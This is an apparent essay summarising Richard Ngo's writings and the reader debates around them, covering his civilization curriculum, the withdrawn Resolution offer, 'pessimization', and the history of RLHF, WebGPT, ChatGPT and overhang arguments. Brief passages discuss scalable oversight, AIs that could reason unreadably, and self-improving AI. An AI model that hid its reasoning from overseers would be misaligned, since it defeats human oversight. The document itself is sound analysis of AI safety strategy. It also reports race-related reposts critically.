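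AI has its own discussion in week 10. Ngo and Burja expect it to make the coming decades extremely unpredictable, so they offer a starting point for discussing how to steer civilization rather than detailed strategies. One reader didn't see how studying these old problems would help anyone navigate the arrival of AGI. Another replied that the power gap between elites and everyone else matters a great deal, because AI will tend to widen it and could make it permanent.

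The curriculum's premise drew stronger objections. A reader called it "objectively false" that the West has lost these abilities. Cities in the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia and Croatia are among the safest in the world, Spain has doubled its high-speed rail since 2010 to nearly 4,000 km, and several big American cities recently recorded their lowest murder rates since the 1950s and 1960s. These examples seriously weaken the premise. Some Western countries clearly build or govern badly, and the same reader called Britain's HS2 railway a disaster. But if Spain can build railways, Britain's failure to do so probably isn't caused by something the two share as Western countries.

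Another reader asked why the curriculum focuses on crime and bureaucracy when most people face bigger threats, such as losing their job or home or going without healthcare, which the reader blamed on exploitation by elites. Ngo replied that the curriculum has plenty about that, but that much of this exploitation doesn't even enrich the elites. He said American healthcare consumes huge sums and still makes many doctors miserable. He thinks losing a job or home would be less frightening if overregulation hadn't damaged the labour and housing markets. The reader answered that people had the same fears in England in the early 1800s, Turkey in the 1920s and India in the 1980s, and doubted that overregulation was equally to blame in all of them. Even a healthy market can favour employers over workers, or landlords over tenants.

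### The dispute with Resolution

Ngo says this curriculum led Resolution to withdraw its job offer to him in 2026. He would have been a staff research scientist and wouldn't have managed anyone. He says Irving wanted to hire academics who were new to alignment and worried that Ngo's posts on X would put them off. As far as Ngo could tell, nobody in particular had complained. Irving also told him that equivalent left-wing posts would have led to the same decision. No public statement from Resolution has been found, so its reasons are known only through Ngo.

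The only thread Irving specifically cited was about different views of nationhood, and it led to a polite exchange with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Several readers were puzzled that anyone would object to the thread. But one looked at Ngo's 20 most recent posts and reposts and found stronger grounds for objection. One repost was about the Great Replacement, the idea that immigrants are replacing white populations. Another endorsed "race realism", which in this debate mostly meant the belief that races differ genetically in intelligence. A third, from an account called Department of Deportations, was about non-white sex criminals.

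Other readers quoted more of that account's posts and called them cruel and racist. Ngo said he had reposted it only once and hadn't known what its other posts were like. He found many of them "exaggerated and distasteful but containing a kernel of important truth". But he wouldn't call them reprehensible, because he thinks liberal norms have decayed in ways that make those norms useful to the illiberal left. He later admitted that he had been defensive in the thread and should have spoken up more about Donald Trump's bad behaviour, including corruption.

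The best argument from Ngo's critics is about hiring him rather than talking to him, and it doesn't depend on how bad the posts were. Even if he did excellent work and treated everyone well, Resolution could lose more than it gained if other good researchers stayed away. Some critics also thought a person's politics could be a fair reason to trust them less with alignment work, which involves moral and philosophical judgment.

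Ngo's defenders thought that an organisation trying to do original research has to tolerate uncomfortable ideas. One said that his opinions were milder than those of about 35% of Americans, so excluding people like him would rule out a large part of the country. Another reader replied that few of those Americans are AI researchers, and guessed that Resolution was losing at most 10% of its potential recruits. Nobody in the thread could settle this without knowing whom Resolution hoped to hire. Ngo thought that withdrawing the offer was wrong, both ethically and for Resolution's own goals, though he allowed that an organisation could reasonably hire mainly for research directions it had already chosen. He also regretted not mentioning the curriculum before he accepted the job.

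Ngo had told Resolution that speaking openly about controversial topics helps AGI go well. One reason is that academia has struggled to come to terms with AGI, which he thinks has a lot to do with how academia has changed over the past century. (His Manifold interview has a 25-minute chapter on alignment research and academia.) Another is that he thinks colonialism is probably the best example of more capable groups taking power from less capable ones, and that discussions of AI risk would be less vague if people were less afraid to analyse colonialism honestly.

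The colonialism example is persuasive because researchers who won't study conquest miss useful evidence about how weaker groups lose power. But it supports studying history more than it supports the reposts, and Ngo says he doesn't consider the Department of Deportations account "robustly good". A reader also found a weakness in his explanation of academia. Women entered it in large numbers in the Soviet Union too, without causing wokeness in Russia, so feminization can't fully explain what happened in the West.

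Ngo's last argument is about strategy. He says taboos are why the populist upheavals of the past decade surprised almost all intellectuals. He believes AI safety would be in a much better position if it had been more committed to seeking the truth ten years ago, partly because its policy advocates would have been less likely to side with the Democrats and alienate Trump's supporters. A reader disagreed, pointing to the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill with backing from both parties. The reader expects AI safety to become a partisan issue by 2028 whatever the movement's members say, because any issue American voters care about enough becomes partisan.

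## Why does Ngo think the AI safety movement has worked against its own goals?

Ngo blames AI safety's troubles partly on politics and partly on pessimization, the tendency to bring about the opposite of what you want. He discussed pessimization in a 2025 newsletter essay, and in 2026 he used it to explain how researchers who feared AGI ended up speeding up its development.

### How people get the opposite of what they want

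In direct pessimization, someone else chooses their actions by how much they will hurt you, out of sadism or revenge or to make a threat believable. The harm can't be a mere side effect. A state that punishes a burglar to frighten others is doing this, because it relies on his suffering to scare them, but a state that locks him up only to stop him from burgling is not.

Indirect pessimization can happen without an enemy, because people who care about a goal invent arguments and tools for affecting it that others can use for the opposite purpose. For example, if campaigners defend higher education by arguing that it makes people more progressive, they give anyone who doesn't want that effect a reason to restrict higher education. Unless everyone likes the promised result, each argument of this kind creates some opponents, who may outnumber the new supporters.

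Ngo argues that early AI safety advocates told people AGI could be enormously powerful and dangerous but had few suggestions for what to do about it. He thinks much of the awareness they raised therefore went into founding companies that are now racing to build AGI.

In perverse pessimization, a group sabotages the aim it professes. One cause is fear of success, since a group's prestige and even its existence can depend on the problem it's supposed to solve. Ngo gives the example of incel communities, whose members badly want a partner but would lose their community if they found one. The other cause is vice signalling, where people show how powerful they are by openly flouting their own side's values. Ngo cites Gerald Ratner, a jewellery chief executive who called his own products "total crap". Ngo suspects that vice signalling is common in law, finance and politics, but one executive's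 joke is weak evidence for that. He thinks the two causes reinforce each other, because in a group that admires cynicism, anyone who achieves the official goal becomes a target, so people learn to fear achieving it.

Ngo doesn't think pessimization always prevails. Groups that sabotage themselves grow weaker, and healthier rivals can replace them, though replacement is a terrible way to fix a government. He also hopes that virtues such as courage and integrity protect people against pessimization.

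A critic on LessWrong thought the concept did more harm than good, and that ordinary failures explained Ngo's examples. Activists take on hard problems among many opponents, so they often lose, and afterwards they seem to have been involved with whoever made things worse. One big mistake can undo years of good work, as opposition to nuclear power may have done for environmentalists. Opportunists also take up any cause that becomes popular, and many people heard that AI would be huge but missed the warning about the threat. The critic thought activists should be compared with whoever would have taken their place. Without the AI safety movement, that might have been optimistic futurists who barely noticed the risks.

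The critic also worried that "pessimization" would become an easy insult for anyone who tries something hard and fails. Ngo's essay itself warns against using the word as a bludgeon, and he replied that specifying the mechanisms more formally was a major research goal of his. They partly agreed, since the critic also thinks activists should check themselves against the failures Ngo lists. I think the remaining disagreement is about how to recognize pessimization. The perverse kind makes a distinctive prediction, that groups will resist outside solutions to their own problem, while the indirect kind is much harder to tell from bad luck.

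### Three waves of AI safety

In a 2025 talk, Ngo divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. The first was orientation, which he dated, a little arbitrarily, from 2005 to 2013. People were working out what was going on in the world, and places like LessWrong and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute introduced the big ideas. The second was mobilization, when people started trying to have a large effect. Open Philanthropy, which became the movement's main funder, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* both date from this period.

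Ngo called for sociopolitical thinking in the third wave, and his account of indirect pessimization helps explain why. To predict the effects of its warnings, a movement has to understand the companies, officials and investors who hear them, which takes more than being right about the technology.

### From prosaic alignment to ChatGPT

Ngo tells the history at length in *What just happened?*, a series of LessWrong posts from 2026. The part about pessimization had been posted by 24 August, and he planned several more parts. It is unconfirmed whether later parts have been published, or whether any of the series appeared in the newsletter.

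Ngo says the movement planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities but mostly did the reverse. One bad habit was "jumping down the slippery slope", or deciding that an outcome is inevitable and then helping it happen sooner. Ngo quotes an email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google had better do it first. One reader disagreed with this diagnosis, saying Altman might simply have seen a chance to gain power and taken it.

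Ngo calls what went wrong among researchers "pragmatic alignment". The term covers people who made or accepted arguments about the expected effects of their work on AGI, but almost never called out anyone who misused such arguments. He thinks such reasoning is easy to abuse because the future could go so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which their preferred job helps.

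Ngo's account centers on Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose public writing did much to change the field. Christiano argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, which needs no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that researchers should work out how to align it. He also expected more gradual progress in AI than Yudkowsky did. Ngo thinks both predictions have proved correct. But he thinks Christiano was wrong to treat prosaic alignment as an alternative to understanding intelligence, because people might need a deeper understanding of intelligence to align a prosaic AGI.

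Christiano then joined OpenAI. Around 2018, researchers there and at DeepMind had several proposals for scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AIs more capable than themselves. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which combines many systems that imitate humans into a more capable one, and Geoffrey Irving proposed having AIs debate each other. But Ngo says the engineering they actually did was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers began with simple behaviours in toy environments, moved on to language models, and eventually produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

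Meanwhile Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was pushing OpenAI to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this internally and Irving supported it. John Schulman worked on WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research because a model that could look things up would be more honest. A colleague on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled arguing at the time that this was obviously a bad justification. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and used techniques from InstructGPT, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

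Ngo's best reply to the excuse that somebody else would soon have built a chatbot anyway is to look at who else was building one. At DeepMind, Irving helped start its first large language model and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic had an early version of Claude, which it held back until after ChatGPT came out. So people who worried about alignment were deeply involved in all three projects, and each group could point to the others as proof that holding back was useless.

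Ngo includes himself in this criticism. He admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once downvoted a LessWrong post criticising AI companies because he was afraid of alienating his future employer.

### Was RLHF worth it?

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF, and Ngo quotes him at some length. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to copy good conversations. He also thinks that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, slowing progress at first but making the later jump more abrupt. He never regarded RLHF as a complete solution. By 2017 he already expected it to work fairly well on language models, and his main fear was never that an AI would kill everyone because it didn't understand that people would disapprove.

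Ngo answers the point about ChatGPT with Christiano's own research. He reads the InstructGPT results as showing that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. He also mentions Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which he says was unhinged and had no RLHF. The researcher Beth Barnes objected that the InstructGPT model had been trained on the preferences of similar raters, which would inflate its score. Ngo first said this didn't change much, then conceded that it might greatly reduce the model's advantage. He still finds it suspicious that Christiano's retrospective didn't discuss the result. That's a reasonable complaint about the retrospective, but it doesn't show how much later a chatbot like ChatGPT would have arrived without RLHF.

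A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had, at the time, praised an OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text. He liked that its researchers had foreseen that the method would break down if pushed too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo called the praise surprising, and said it moved him somewhat away from thinking that the RLHF work went wrong predictably, and towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

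### Overhang arguments

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that could make AI progress suddenly jump. Suppose nobody spends much on training AI for years, and then a company finds a method that works. Everyone can then raise their spending tenfold almost at once, so AI may go from harmless to dangerous before anyone has time to react. If people had been spending heavily all along, there would be less room for a jump. For this reason, Christiano argued that a world where it costs $10 billion to train a transformative AI is significantly better than one where it costs $1 billion.

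Ngo thinks people used this argument to excuse whatever they already wanted to do. Each sped up one ingredient of AI progress and assumed that another would limit the overall pace. But people in AI safety found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and even the supply of researchers, until hardly anything was left to limit it. He calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps". People usually fall back on the argument that chips are hard to make, but AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and some of that money goes into making more chips.

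Ngo also remembers Altman telling him that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang again. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

One reader thought Ngo had the argument wrong. On this reader's account, the claim was that although work on capabilities makes AGI arrive sooner, each further step will take longer once AI gets close to dangerous, because fewer spare chips will be available. Time matters most at that stage, since researchers can study nearly dangerous systems and politicians might listen. The same reply applies to another of Ngo's objections, that many safety researchers now expect AIs to improve their own software explosively without needing new hardware, because such an explosion would still be slower on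 fewer chips.

I think this saves the argument's logic but not its application to ChatGPT. The argument only works if showing people what AI can do doesn't also make them buy far more chips, and the same reader granted that those purchases could undermine it. Another reader thought the timing looked about as bad as possible, because AI may start improving itself just when spending on hardware is growing fastest.

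### What Ngo concludes, and what his critics dispute

Ngo is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because he says judging this would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. But he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. By accountability he means honest public discussion, which should guide whom people work for and fund. He wants to give up "alignment research" as a rallying cry, though he still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important.

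Several readers replied that Ngo can't skip the question about consequences so easily, because to know that people achieved the opposite of their goal, you have to know roughly what would have happened without them. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, made this argument most clearly. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano, and that he should change course if it had made things worse, but he didn't think Ngo had shown that it had. Marks said today's AIs could have been far more destructive, reasoned in a form nobody can read, or been useless for safety research. He thinks past alignment work deserves some credit for avoiding this.

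Ngo agreed that many things have gone better than he expected, but attributed most of this to luck. When another reader pressed him, he said he didn't feel able to show that the costs had outweighed the benefits. He wants people to assume that arguments based on hard-to-check claims about what would otherwise happen are rationalizations, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising their own employer. The reader thought this norm would rule out too many good plans. It would also create a problem for Ngo's own argument, because the claim that safety researchers made things worse depends on what would have happened without them, which is also hard to check.

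Ngo says that "pessimizing" means pushing in the wrong direction, not reaching the worst outcome. One reader thought it should at least mean doing worse than if you had never tried. By that standard, the movement as a whole may well have helped alignment at any given level of AI capability, even if it could have helped much more by refusing to build AI. The charge fits particular decisions better. The same reader thought it plausible for the founding of Anthropic, if that drew people away from safety work and into capabilities.

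Another, duller explanation is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak. If you tell enough people that AGI matters, some of them will try to build it. On this view, there may have been no better plan, so it isn't clear that anyone made an avoidable mistake. Some evidence for this comes from a reader who had worked on a study called *Safetywashing*. The reader said that about half the safety benchmarks the study tested correlated closely with general capabilities, so a lot of safety progress may come with progress in capabilities. But while this explains why honest research had side effects, it doesn't explain why people called WebGPT alignment research.

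Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, thought Ngo was too kind to the movement's founders. Ngo had called the early rationalist community a beacon of intellectual clarity. Dai pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had planned for years to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and possibly only one philosopher. Dai thought this showed that people in general are very bad at strategy and philosophy, and that the movement lacked such clarity even before outside money and prestige arrived.

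Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited its public statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and the account of a former employee. Ngo also argued that the plan would do little damage if it failed, because MIRI meant to solve agent foundations before building anything. He found Dai's scepticism too general to be of much use, but Dai replied that it had been useful, since it had led Dai to criticise MIRI's plan and later to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Ngo seems to have accepted some of this, because in the later post he describes MIRI as having tried to build AGI itself and refers readers to Dai.

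Ngo's alternative is high-integrity scientific research aimed at deep understanding, above all in agent foundations. His critics have a strong point here, because agent foundations has produced little that anyone can use on current AI. One early contributor called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, with little connection to the AIs companies are building. Another reader suspected that intelligence is too messy for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that physics must have looked hopelessly messy before Newton, and biology before Darwin, so it's hard to tell a messy subject from one that people don't understand yet. That's true, but the same argument would justify patience with almost any theory. Marks thought Ngo was overconfident in his ability to recognise real progress without practical results to check it against.

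If the theory did succeed, it might also speed up capabilities. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, noticed that Ngo praises conceptual breakthroughs for driving science while blaming alignment researchers for making AI more capable. A real breakthrough in understanding agents could increase capabilities more than RLHF did. Ngo said she had found a deep gap in his argument that he would need to bridge. He has intuitions about why agent foundations would help alignment more than capabilities, but he hasn't yet turned them into an argument.

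Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agreed with much of the history but doubted that people could live by Ngo's advice. In early 2023 his group discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think in and software to help them act as agents. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and went on working on theory. It got almost no credit for this, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Meanwhile Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, became well known for leaving OpenAI and warning about it. Had he refused to join, he might never have had an audience.

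Ngo replied that he mainly wants to reach a small group who can already bear such sacrifices, since the rationalists also started small. But he accepted that the problem applies to him. He is recommending integrity while having money and prestige from working at OpenAI, and he said this should make people more sceptical of both him and his advice.
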